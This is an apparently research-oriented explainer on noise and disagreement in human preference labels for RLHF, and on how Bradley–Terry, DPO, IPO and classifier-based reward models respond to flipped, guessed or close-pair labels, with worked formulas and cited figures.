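The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists instructions, fatigue, expertise and interface design among the things that change people's judgements. Anthropic had trouble with instructions while collecting HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In early trials, crowdworkers had to provoke a model into harmful behaviour and then pick its least harmful response, which confused some of them and often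 led to errors in the data. The prompts can be unclear too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that annotators marked about 8 per cent of the reward-model prompts as ambiguous.

Agreement rates measure how reproducible labels are, so they don't reveal errors that annotators share. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, because they were not expected to check facts. When two annotators are both fooled by a fake link, their labels agree but can still be wrong.

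### Forced choices

An annotator who sees no difference between two responses but has to pick one will guess, and the dataset records the guess as a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a position paper, places annotations on a scale from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers with no preference behind them. It argues that the field has no tools yet for telling where a given label falls on this scale.

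Random guesses do little harm to the Bradley–Terry model, which can represent an even split with a reward gap of zero. Guesses that follow a habit do more harm. If annotators who can't choose pick the longer response 60 per cent of the time, the fitted model gives that response a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, on those pairs, even though the annotators had no preference.

Binary preference datasets are a poor guide to how often people see no difference, because developers usually remove indifference from the final data. Anthropic's crowdworkers could indicate how strong their preference was, and the company discarded every comparison with the weakest setting, so HH-RLHF contains no ties. InstructGPT's ranking screen encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but the loss in the paper is defined only for pairs with a winner and a loser. OpenAI's earlier *Learning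 to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had annotators compare summaries on a nine-point confidence scale, and excluded answers of indifference when calculating agreement.

### Agreement between annotators

*Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately and compared this with asking for a single overall preference. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, had people label 300 randomly chosen pairs as a check.

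| Source | Whose labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | Annotator and researcher, summaries from one model | 77% ± 2 |
| | Two researchers, summaries from the same model | 73% ± 4 |
| | Two annotators, training data | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Two annotators who produced training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
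| | Two annotators who did not | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 | Crowdworker and researcher | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.0% |
| | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.5% |
| | Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.7% |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Two annotators | almost 80% |

The rows differ in task, people involved and how close the responses were, so small differences between their figures mean little. Older figures can be even harder to compare. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that researchers and annotators agreed 44 per cent of the time on one task and 38 per cent on another. They were choosing the best of several texts, so chance agreement was well below 50 per cent.

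The HH-RLHF figure looks especially poor given that Anthropic had already removed the weakest preferences. But it comes from about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is about five percentage points. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. They had selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement. Screening does not guarantee agreement, however. In the InstructGPT study, the annotators who took no screening test and produced no training data agreed with each other more often than the screened group did.

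In the Safe RLHF comparison, asking about one quality at a time raised agreement by five to seven percentage points, probably because two people can agree that one response is more helpful and the other is safer, but still disagree about which is better overall.

### What 73 per cent agreement can mean

If two annotators each independently pick the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73 per cent then requires a p of only about 0.84, so about 16 per cent of labels are wrong, which is less than the 27 per cent of pairs on which the annotators disagree.

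Different datasets can produce that agreement rate. Every pair could have a reward gap of about 1.65, with no flipped labels. Every pair could have an obvious winner, with annotators flipping 16 per cent of labels. Or 46 per cent of pairs could have an obvious winner, with annotators guessing on the other 54 per cent. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that people can also disagree because they want different things.

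Collecting several labels per pair helps to rule out guesswork as the main source of disagreement, because taking a majority vote doesn't make guesses more accurate. In the summarisation project, annotators agreed with researchers 72 per cent of the time on pairs with several labels, and taking the most common of three labels raised this to 77 per cent. Agreement should have risen to about 78 per cent if every pair had the same gap between responses and researchers were as noisy as annotators, and not at all if all the disagreement had come from guesswork. The result suggests that in most disagreements one response was better and extra labels could identify it. It doesn't distinguish random choice from flipped labels, since voting reduces both in the same way.

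In the same project, researchers agreed with each other about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from a single trained model, and about 80 per cent of the time on the easiest, between a machine summary and a human one. Choice randomness would produce this pattern, but flips at a constant rate would not on their own. Agreement was about 95 per cent on comparisons the researchers had discussed. Discussion may have exposed details that one of them had missed, but colleagues also tend to defer to each other.

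*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar pattern in HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset in which several annotators grade each preference from slight to strong. The researchers held out one annotator's judgement and looked at pairs on which the others all favoured the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with the others more often when their preferences were stronger. When the researchers instead compared the combined label with the same annotations that had produced it, agreement was 100 per cent at every strength by construction, so that comparison could not reveal the pattern.

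Anthropic also found that its reward models trained only on helpfulness data predicted choices in held-out comparisons correctly at close to the rates given by the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model can match the formula this way even when some labels are flipped, because the held-out labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels and the model can fit both by learning smaller score gaps. Estimating the number of wrong labels requires other methods, such as checking each label against an ensemble of reward models.

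### Close pairs and ties

Close pairs arise partly from how developers collect data. They often take both responses from the same model, and as that model improves, both responses are more likely to be good. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that a reward model is less accurate on pairs in which both responses score above a threshold, and that its accuracy falls further as the threshold rises. Good responses tend to have similar scores, which may explain part of the drop. The researchers add that telling good responses apart may take more ability, and that their data contained few excellent responses to learn from.

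Platforms that let people declare a tie give a more direct measure of indifference. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) calculated tie rates on Chatbot Arena for pairs of language models that had at least 200 judgements naming a winner. The median tie rate was 11.4 per cent, rising to 21.1 per cent among pairs whose win rates were between 40 and 60 per cent.

These rates describe pairs of models and are weaker evidence about pairs of responses. Two models can win equally often because their answers are similar, or because each is clearly better on half the prompts. Visitors still named a winner in almost four out of five judgements between near-even models. The higher figure may also be based on very few cases, since only six of the 34 well-sampled model pairs in Lee's main analysis were near-even.

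Lee also found that 14 per cent of comparisons in an image dataset and 41 per cent of model pairs on a coding platform fell in the same near-even range. These shares are rough because the analysis included comparisons with as few as ten judgements. With ten judgements, a perfectly even contest will produce a win rate outside the 40 to 60 per cent range about one time in three.

Tie rates also depend on the annotators. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to compare Chinese paintings from their own specialities. Some never declared a tie, while one did so in 25.7 per cent of comparisons. A 15 per cent tie rate in a language-model dataset could therefore mean that the responses were moderately similar, or that some annotators declared ties more readily than others.

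Even pairs selected for their differences can produce many ties. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to one of their own ChatGPT queries, one that drew on stored personal information and one that did not. A language model had picked the queries for which this information changed the response most. Of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks, 148 (18 per cent) were ties, and only 291 recorded a preference strong enough for the researchers to use in their reward model.

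Discarding ties makes a preference look stronger than it was. If A wins 40 judgements, B wins 30 and another 30 are ties, A's win rate is 57 per cent without the ties and 55 per cent when each tie counts as half a win for each side. The two-point difference matters because the number of judgements needed to detect a preference rises steeply as the win rate approaches 50 per cent.

### How many judgements a small difference needs

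Suppose people prefer A to B 55 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 judgements, A's observed share has a standard error of about five percentage points, as large as the difference itself. To reach significance at the 5 per cent level, the observed share has to be 1.96 standard errors away from one half. To reach it in 80 per cent of samples (a power of 80 per cent), the true share has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in total. With n judgements the standard error is about 0.5/√n, so

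n = (2.80 × 0.5 / 0.05)², or about 780.

Lee uses a power of 90 per cent, which raises the requirement to about 1,050. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

| True preference for A | Reward gap | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,910 | 6,570 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 200 | 260 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 50 | 70 |

Lee describes up to 500 judgements as a typical budget for a pair of models on Chatbot Arena, so failing to find a winner with that many is weak evidence that the two are equally good. The formula also assumes independent judgements. With a correlation of only 0.0001 between judgements, the 1,050 judgements needed become about 1,170. At 0.001, no number is enough, because averaging can't remove an error that all the judgements share. Lee found almost no such correlation on Chatbot Arena, where nearly every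 judgement concerns a new prompt. Correlation is a more realistic worry for RLHF data, since at one stage about 20 crowdworkers had produced some 80 per cent of Anthropic's comparisons.

RLHF datasets usually have a single label per pair, and two more labels would barely help to identify a close pair. When the true preference is 55 per cent, a majority of three labels picks the better response 57 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when the true preference is 84 per cent. A reward model can pool labels from similar pairs, so it needs roughly 780 labels for each small difference in quality it is supposed to learn, rather than for each pair.

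### Repeating the same judgement

Asking the same person the same question twice rules out differences between people as a source of disagreement. If annotators differ only in fixed tastes, as Sun and colleagues assume when they interpret Bradley–Terry noise, each annotator should give the same answer both times.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, includes a small test of whether people repeat their preferences. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68.0 per cent). They did so for 34 of the 46 responses they had originally called "much better" (73.9 per cent) and 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (58.6 per cent). The mismatches may include answers of "about the same" in the second session as well as reversals.

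The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but the test is too small to establish it. Even if all 75 repeats were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The repeats aren't fully independent, because only ten people took part and one inconsistent person could supply several mismatches. The researchers still used the result to justify testing their reward models only on "much better" labels. The HelpSteer3 analysis and the gap between easy and hard summaries support that choice better.

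The evidence that people often change their answers is stronger. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, painting experts each repeated 30 comparisons, with at least ten others in between, and matched their earlier answers between 78.3 and 93.3 per cent of the time. They were specialists using a detailed scoring guide, and they had far less than three days to forget their first choices. Fixed differences in taste therefore can't account for all the noise in preference labels. However, we can't tell from a second answer whether the first was a slip or an honest judgement that could have gone either way.

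### Labels written by language models

In *TaP*, language models consistently agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time, while people judging the same 300 pairs agreed almost 80 per cent of the time. Agreement between models and people was mostly close to 80 per cent, and 90.33 per cent at most. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, a language model guided by human-verified examples matched a set of human labels more often than an unguided model or new human annotators did.

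These overall rates don't show whether models also become less consistent on close pairs. Repeat tests may not show it either, because a model that always selects its most probable answer will normally give the same label for the same prompt each time, however similar the responses are. The model may still favour the longer response or the one presented first, and on close pairs even a slight bias can decide the label. Presenting each pair in both orders would expose the order bias, since the label would change with the order, but not the length bias. Several models trained on similar data could share that length bias, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

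The memory experiment offers some evidence that models used to label preferences share a bias. On pairs where people had a clear preference, a language-model judge agreed with them 59.6 per cent of the time and existing reward models averaged 58.8 per cent, even though both had access to the users' stored information. Both also chose the personalised response substantially more often than the users did. Random flips would have produced errors in both directions. Averaging the labels of several such models would not correct a bias they share.

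## What does Bradley–Terry training do with a wrong or close label?

A preference dataset records a slip, a guess and a considered judgement all as a win for one response, so the Bradley–Terry loss treats them identically. Whether a bad label does lasting harm therefore depends on what the reward model already predicts for that pair and on how annotators labelled similar pairs.

### How hard each label pulls

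The slope of the loss gives each label a weight of 1 − p in moving the reward gap towards its recorded winner, where p is the probability that the model gives to that winner. The weight is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.05 when the model scores the recorded winner 3 higher than the loser, and 0.95 when it scores the winner 3 lower. The labels that the model most confidently contradicts therefore get the most weight, whether the model or the annotator is wrong.

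*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says a label's weight is largest when the two responses have similar scores. This is true only of pairs that the model already ranks as the label does. A flipped label on a pair with an obvious winner can have almost twice the weight of a label on a close pair.

Correct labels on the same pair limit the effect of a wrong one. Suppose nine of ten annotators choose A and one chooses B by mistake, and let d be A's score minus B's. Each label for A raises d with a gradient of size 1 − σ(d), and the label for B lowers it with a gradient of size σ(d). These balance when 9(1 − σ(d)) = σ(d), which gives σ(d) = 0.9 and d = ln 9, or about 2.2. At that point the mistaken label's gradient is nine times as large as that of each correct label.

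### Random flips shrink the gaps

Given enough labels with 10 per cent of them flipped, the model matches the resulting win rate, 0.1 + 0.8σ(d) for a true gap of d, by fitting a gap of

ln[(0.1 + 0.8σ(d)) / (0.9 − 0.8σ(d))].

| True reward gap | Fitted gap, 10% flipped | Fitted gap, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
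| Infinite | 2.20 | 1.39 |

At a 10 per cent label-flip rate, Bradley–Terry training preserves the sign of every reward gap but shrinks its size. Small gaps shrink by about a fifth and large ones by much more, because no learned gap can exceed ln 9 (about 2.2).

Other kinds of noise shrink all gaps by the same factor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates annotators who become less careful as a temperature rises. Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so if annotators labelled a pair correctly 90 per cent of the time, their accuracy on it falls to 75 per cent. A developer can offset this in policy training by halving the penalty weight β. No single β offsets flipped labels, because they shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones. Forcing annotators to pick a winner when they see a tie also shrinks gaps.

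Flipped labels also make comparisons inconsistent with one another. If A leads B by 2, B leads C by 2, and 10 per cent of labels are flipped, the win rates for these two pairs each imply a gap of 1.42, or 2.83 in total, but A's win rate over C implies a gap of only 2.05. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit puts neighbouring responses 1.21 apart and A 2.43 above C. This exceeds the ceiling of ln 9 (about 2.20) because the ceiling applies only when the model can match a pair's own win rate.

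Labels may be flipped more often in one direction than the other. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proposes a loss that resists flips and proves that, under certain conditions, training with uneven flip rates is equivalent to training with a single rate, because either response can be listed first.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped up to half the labels in HH-RLHF before training Bradley–Terry reward models. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average reward gap halved when 16 per cent of labels were flipped. For one with 2 billion, it halved at 33 per cent. The formula predicts halving at 25 per cent for close pairs and at a lower percentage for wide ones, so it does not explain the larger model's result.

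Swapping 10 per cent of labels lowered accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy depends on which response has the higher reward, so a developer who monitors only accuracy can miss a large shrinkage in the gaps between rewards. About 11 per cent of the model's preferences also reversed at that swap rate. These reversals presumably corrected nearly as many predictions as they made wrong. With half the labels swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, but the model still ranked responses. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39.

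Replacing labels with random ones is milder than swapping them, since some are right by chance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains on graded labels, reports that average accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, fell from 84.3 to 75.7 per cent when half the training labels were random.

Errors that follow a habit can do worse than shrink gaps. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who pay partial attention to quality and otherwise fall back on defaults, such as a liking for concise answers. If attention is equal on all pairs and each response has a fixed default appeal, the Bradley–Terry model fits the resulting labels perfectly, with

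fitted reward = attention × true reward + default appeal.

Suppose attention is 0.5 and B's conciseness gives it a default advantage of 0.3. If A is better by 2, the fitted gap still favours A by 0.7 (0.5 × 2 − 0.3). If A is better by only 0.4, the fitted gap favours B by 0.1 (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1). The default can therefore reverse close pairs while leaving clear ones in order. The paper proves that comparisons alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults without further assumptions.

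### When the network memorises a guess

The flip formula assumes that the model is fitted to a win rate. When each pair has only one label, this requires pooling similar pairs. If the network memorises each pair instead, training keeps widening the gap between the two responses' rewards.

Suppose the network can set one pair's gap freely, starts at zero and takes small gradient steps. If t is the step size times the number of steps, the gap d satisfies

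e^d + d = 1 + t.

The reward gap between the recorded winner and loser reaches 0.44 at training time t = 1, 2.2 at t = 10 and 4.6 at t = 100. Its growth slows but never stops. At a gap of 4.6, the model gives the recorded winner a 99 per cent chance of being preferred, even if the annotator guessed. The gap would grow in exactly the same way if the annotator had a clear preference.

Real networks fall between full pooling and full memorising. If 100 of 1,000 similar pairs have flipped labels, a network that learns only what the pairs have in common settles at a gap of 2.2, where 900 correct labels with a weight of 0.1 each balance 100 flipped ones with a weight of 0.9 each. Each flipped label then pushes the network to learn the details that distinguish its pair nine times as strongly as a correct label does. If training continues, the network is therefore likely to memorise the flipped labels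 first, which is another reason to stop after a single pass.

Generalising across pairs can average out a lot of noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated annotators labelled each pair once by the Bradley–Terry rule, and 33.6 per cent of the 300,000 labels differed from what noiseless annotators would have chosen. The trend the researchers had found with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. Their theory predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend appears. The simulation used the kind of noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so it is not evidence about flips or habits.

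Wrong labels on close pairs may be harder to average out. Wu reversed the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps and, separately, on the 30 per cent with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. For the smaller model, reversing the close pairs changed 40 per cent of predicted preferences, compared with 23 per cent for the clear pairs.

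This is surprising, since a wrong label on a clear pair has the larger gradient weight. Perhaps the qualities that decide clear pairs also appear in many correctly labelled pairs, which outweigh the reversed ones, while finer distinctions appear mainly in close pairs. The test also exaggerates the harm from guessing, because Wu reversed all the close pairs, whereas someone who guesses gets about half of them right. However, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a report on a predecessor of HelpSteer3, says that annotators err more often on slight preferences than on strong ones.

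### Deterministic preferences and IPO

Memorising labels is a particular risk for DPO. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a pair in which everyone prefers A to B. The Bradley–Terry model then requires an infinite reward gap between A and B, so the optimal language model gives B zero probability, however large the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

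This can happen even when preferences are not unanimous. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and a single label always makes the preference look unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separately trained reward model gives some protection, because in practice developers regularise it and its gaps stay finite, so the penalty can still have an effect. DPO has no separate reward model and therefore lacks this protection.

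They trace the problem to the training objective. Their general objective maximises the average of some increasing function of A's win probability, q, minus the usual penalty. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both use the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), as that function. Raising q from 50 to 60 per cent then increases the log-odds as much as raising it from 99 to 99.33 per cent, and the log-odds grow without limit as q approaches 100 per cent.

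Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses q itself, which cannot exceed one. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. DPO's reward gap is βh. IPO replaces DPO's loss with

(h − 1/(2β))².

IPO's target of 1/(2β) for the gap h comes from counting each comparison in both orders. The target is 1/β when the winner is listed first and zero when the loser is. The sum of the two squared errors, (h − 1/β)² + h², is smallest halfway between those values. Unlike DPO's loss, which always falls as the gap widens, IPO's loss rises once the gap passes 1/(2β).

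If a share s of labels favours A and the rest favour B, the IPO loss is smallest at h = (2s − 1)/(2β) and the DPO loss at h = ln(s/(1 − s))/β. At β = 0.1, the two losses have very different effects on the language model's odds of writing A over B.

| Share of labels favouring A | DPO multiplies the odds by | IPO multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7 | 1.6 |
| 80% | about 1 million | 20 |
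| 95% | about 6 trillion | 90 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 |

β has a different meaning in the two methods, so developers have to tune it separately for each. The important difference is in the last row, where IPO has a limit and DPO has none. IPO also responds more evenly to flipped labels. A 10 per cent flip rate multiplies 2s − 1 by 0.8 whatever s is, so all gaps shrink by a fifth, and lowering β by a fifth restores them. But if a network memorises single labels, IPO sets the same target for a guess on a close pair as for a strong preference.

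As its theory predicts, IPO avoided overfitting in a small synthetic choice problem where DPO overfitted, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). But the loss itself has limits. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that its target is relative to the reference model. If the reference model makes the rejected response e^8 times as probable as the chosen one and the target is 5, IPO can reach zero loss with the rejected response still e^3, or about 20, times as probable. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that the loss constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can still drift far from the reference model's, as they can under DPO.

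IPO has not proved better than DPO on language-model benchmarks. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compared both with six other methods, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates in each of its main settings. After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. The benchmarks measure the quality of a model's answers and were not designed to isolate the effect of wrong labels, so IPO could still have an advantage on noisier data. Short training runs may also stop DPO's gaps from growing far enough for IPO's limit to matter.

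IPO has been more useful to theorists. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) bases its main analysis on IPO because IPO's optimal policy has an explicit formula, which DPO's generally lacks. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) develops a version of IPO that uses fresh responses from the model being trained.

DPO also has problems besides noisy labels. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO fails even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The language model in the example cannot represent the ideal probabilities, and whether training moves it in the right direction depends on how often each pair was compared.

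### The distance between two responses

The weight 1 − p describes the pull on the reward gap. How far the network's parameters move also depends on how differently it represents the two responses. In most reward models, the language model turns each response into a long list of numbers, its representation, and a final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of the gradient for the weights in this layer is exactly

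(1 − p) × distance between the two representations.

For the rest of the network, the same product gives an upper bound, up to a constant, if the representations change smoothly with the parameters. The researchers also measured gradients directly and found that, among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew steadily with distance.

The distance between two responses' representations may not match the gap between their rewards. A correct program and a copy with one fatal bug have similar representations, although one is clearly better. Two equally good essays on different themes may have very different representations, so a guessed label on the essays can change the network more than a correct label on the programs. On RewardBench, pairs that tested reasoning had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

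Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' representations, then multiplies the result by a running average of recent distances to keep the size of updates stable. They compared it with the standard loss on two small language models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and two sets of 80,000 preference pairs. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

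| Language model and training data | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

Nearly all the improvement was in reasoning, as the analysis predicts. Results elsewhere were mixed, and the Llama model trained on Skywork data lost 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety. On three harder test sets, NormBT raised overall scores by 0.5 to 4.1 points.

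NormBT reduces the extra influence of pairs that are farther apart but does not remove it. Without NormBT, when a gradient step changes only the final layer, a pair's own reward gap moves in proportion to the square of the distance, so the gap moves a hundred times as much for a pair ten times as far apart. With NormBT, it moves ten times as much.

It is less clear whether NormBT helps with unreliable labels. It gives more weight to pairs of similar responses, whether the annotator noticed a decisive error or saw no difference and guessed. Xie and colleagues justify this weighting on the grounds that similar responses in well-curated datasets often differ in something that matters. Their main experiments vary the language model and the training data, but not the share of wrong labels.

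### Learning only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that developers need only the order of responses. If so, label flips that shrink reward gaps but keep their signs would be harmless. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks every pair as the true reward does. They assume that annotators are right at least half the time on any pair, and more often as the gap in true reward grows. Under that assumption, the ranking that agrees most often with the labels is the true one.

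A plain classifier can learn such a ranking. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, labelling the chosen response a win and the rejected one a loss. The classifier then predicts whether a single response won, and the log-odds of a win serve as that response's reward. Almost any standard classifier can be used, including decision trees, which are hard to train with the Bradley–Terry loss.

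Their guarantee is weaker than the general argument suggests, because it holds only if the learned ranking agrees with more than 85 per cent of the noisy labels. If 16 per cent of labels are wrong, as 73 per cent agreement between annotators can imply, even the true ranking agrees with only 84 per cent of the labels. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well the method works on realistic data.

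Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experimental setups, each with five random seeds. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and six language models (three base models and a fine-tuned version of each), and they varied the sampling method and the quality and number of labels. Existing reward models simulated the annotators. The test was best-of-N selection, in which the trained reward model picked one of 500 responses to each prompt and the simulated annotator scored the pick.

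In experiments with 40,000 labels and error rates from 5 to 38 per cent, Bradley–Terry models did better than classifiers when the error rate was below 10 per cent. As the error rate rose further, classifiers' performance fell less. Classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels when the researchers held annotator quality at an intermediate level. If around 16 per cent of labels in typical human datasets are wrong, these results favour classifiers for selection.

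However, the simulated annotators chose the better response with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the true reward gap and β here measures the annotator's skill, so errors were concentrated on close pairs, just as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The classifiers' advantage therefore can't come from describing the noise better. The experiments also don't show how the methods compare when annotators flip labels on clear pairs as well.

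Wu's experiments suggest that flipped labels damage the order of a reward model's scores as well as the gaps between them. Reward models trained on swapped labels chose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and a model trained on the original labels judged the choices. The choices got progressively worse as the swap rate rose, and at 50 per cent they were no better than random. If swapping had only shrunk the gaps evenly, the choices would not have changed. The damaged reward models still gave their own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so these scores did not show the decline.

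Reward models can learn too little from close pairs, even when the labels are as good as could be expected. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and trained reward models on only the two in the middle of the quality ranking. These models often failed to improve selection. Comparing responses to different prompts, which produced larger quality gaps, helped substantially. Randomly chosen pairs had average gaps similar to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary datasets may have the same weakness.

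The Bradley–Terry formula explains part of this. If responses differ in one feature and the model is learning its weight, the information in a single label is proportional to d²σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), where d is the reward gap. This is greatest at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92 per cent of the time. At a gap of 0.5, it takes seven or eight labels to provide as much information. Labels on very wide gaps also carry less information, because the outcome is nearly certain in advance.

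### When the size of the reward matters

Policy training with a penalty also depends on the size of each reward gap, which a classifier can get wrong even when it ranks the responses correctly. Suppose annotators compare A and B only with each other, and A's reward is higher by d. A then wins with probability σ(d), so the classifier gives A log-odds of d and B log-odds of −d, doubling the true gap. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the classifier puts A 1.42 above B instead of 1. How much the classifier stretches a gap depends on which other responses each response was compared with, so changing β cannot correct it everywhere.

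Flipped labels can also make policy training choose the wrong behaviour without reversing the fitted order of any pair. For example, a language model could adopt one of two writing styles for all prompts. The first improves every response by 1 over the current style. The second improves 40 per cent of responses by 3 and leaves the rest unchanged, so it is better, with an average improvement of 1.2. If annotators compare each style with the current one and flip 10 per cent of their labels, the fitted improvements shrink from 1 to 0.78 and from 3 to 1.83. The second style's average falls to 0.73, so training favours the first.

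Sun and colleagues did not test their classifiers in policy training, because each setup would have required fine-tuning a separate language model. Their experiments are good evidence that a classifier can choose well among finished responses when labels are noisy, but not that its rewards are safe to use for reinforcement learning.

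## When annotators disagree, is the disagreement noise?

Treating a dissenting label as an error makes sense only if the pair has a right answer. Annotators also disagree because they want different things, and then the minority's labels are as accurate as the majority's. A Bradley–Terry fit does not distinguish errors from differences in preference, and in a divided population it can give the higher reward to the response that most people like less.

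### Three populations behind one split

Suppose 60 per cent of labels favour A over B. Everyone may find A slightly better and pick it 60 per cent of the time. It could also be that 60 per cent of people firmly prefer A and 40 per cent firmly prefer B, or that 20 per cent firmly prefer A while the other 80 per cent see no difference and guess. With one forced choice per person and no record of who made it, all three populations produce the same data, so more labels of this kind can't distinguish them.

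Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which additions to the labelling task would separate such cases: showing the same person the same pair twice, and letting people decline to choose.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | People decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone slightly prefers A | 48% | 48% | 0% |
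| 60% firmly prefer A, 40% firmly prefer B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% firmly prefer A, 80% guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The difference between the first two rates measures lasting differences between people. If a choice of A scores +1 and a choice of B scores −1, each person has an average score over many repeats. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the rates is half the variance of these averages across people. For the two firm groups the variance is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and half of this is the 48 points in the table. When 80 per cent of people guess, the difference is only 8 points. With repeats alone, guessing therefore looks much like a slight preference that everyone shares, and telling the two apart requires giving people the option to decline.

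The proof assumes that people answer independently the second time, so someone who remembers a guess and repeats it will look like someone with a firm view. The method also needs a lot of data per pair. The paper's simulations, built to match its theorems, used 512 single labels and up to 64 repeated ones for each question, while RLHF datasets usually have one label per pair. But the relation between the two disagreement rates also holds for their averages over many pairs, so a developer could estimate the average lasting disagreement in a dataset from a modest sample of repeats.

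### When the fit overrules the majority

If 60 per cent of annotators consistently rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 per cent consistently rank them B, C, A, then A beats both B and C with 60 per cent of the votes, and B beats C unanimously. If each pair is compared equally often, A's win rates add up to 1.2, B's to 1.4 and C's to 0.4. The Bradley–Terry fit reproduces these totals, so it puts B first, with a score 0.31 above A's and 1.55 above C's.

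| Comparison | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Policy training with β = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of writing B over A by about 21, although most people prefer A.

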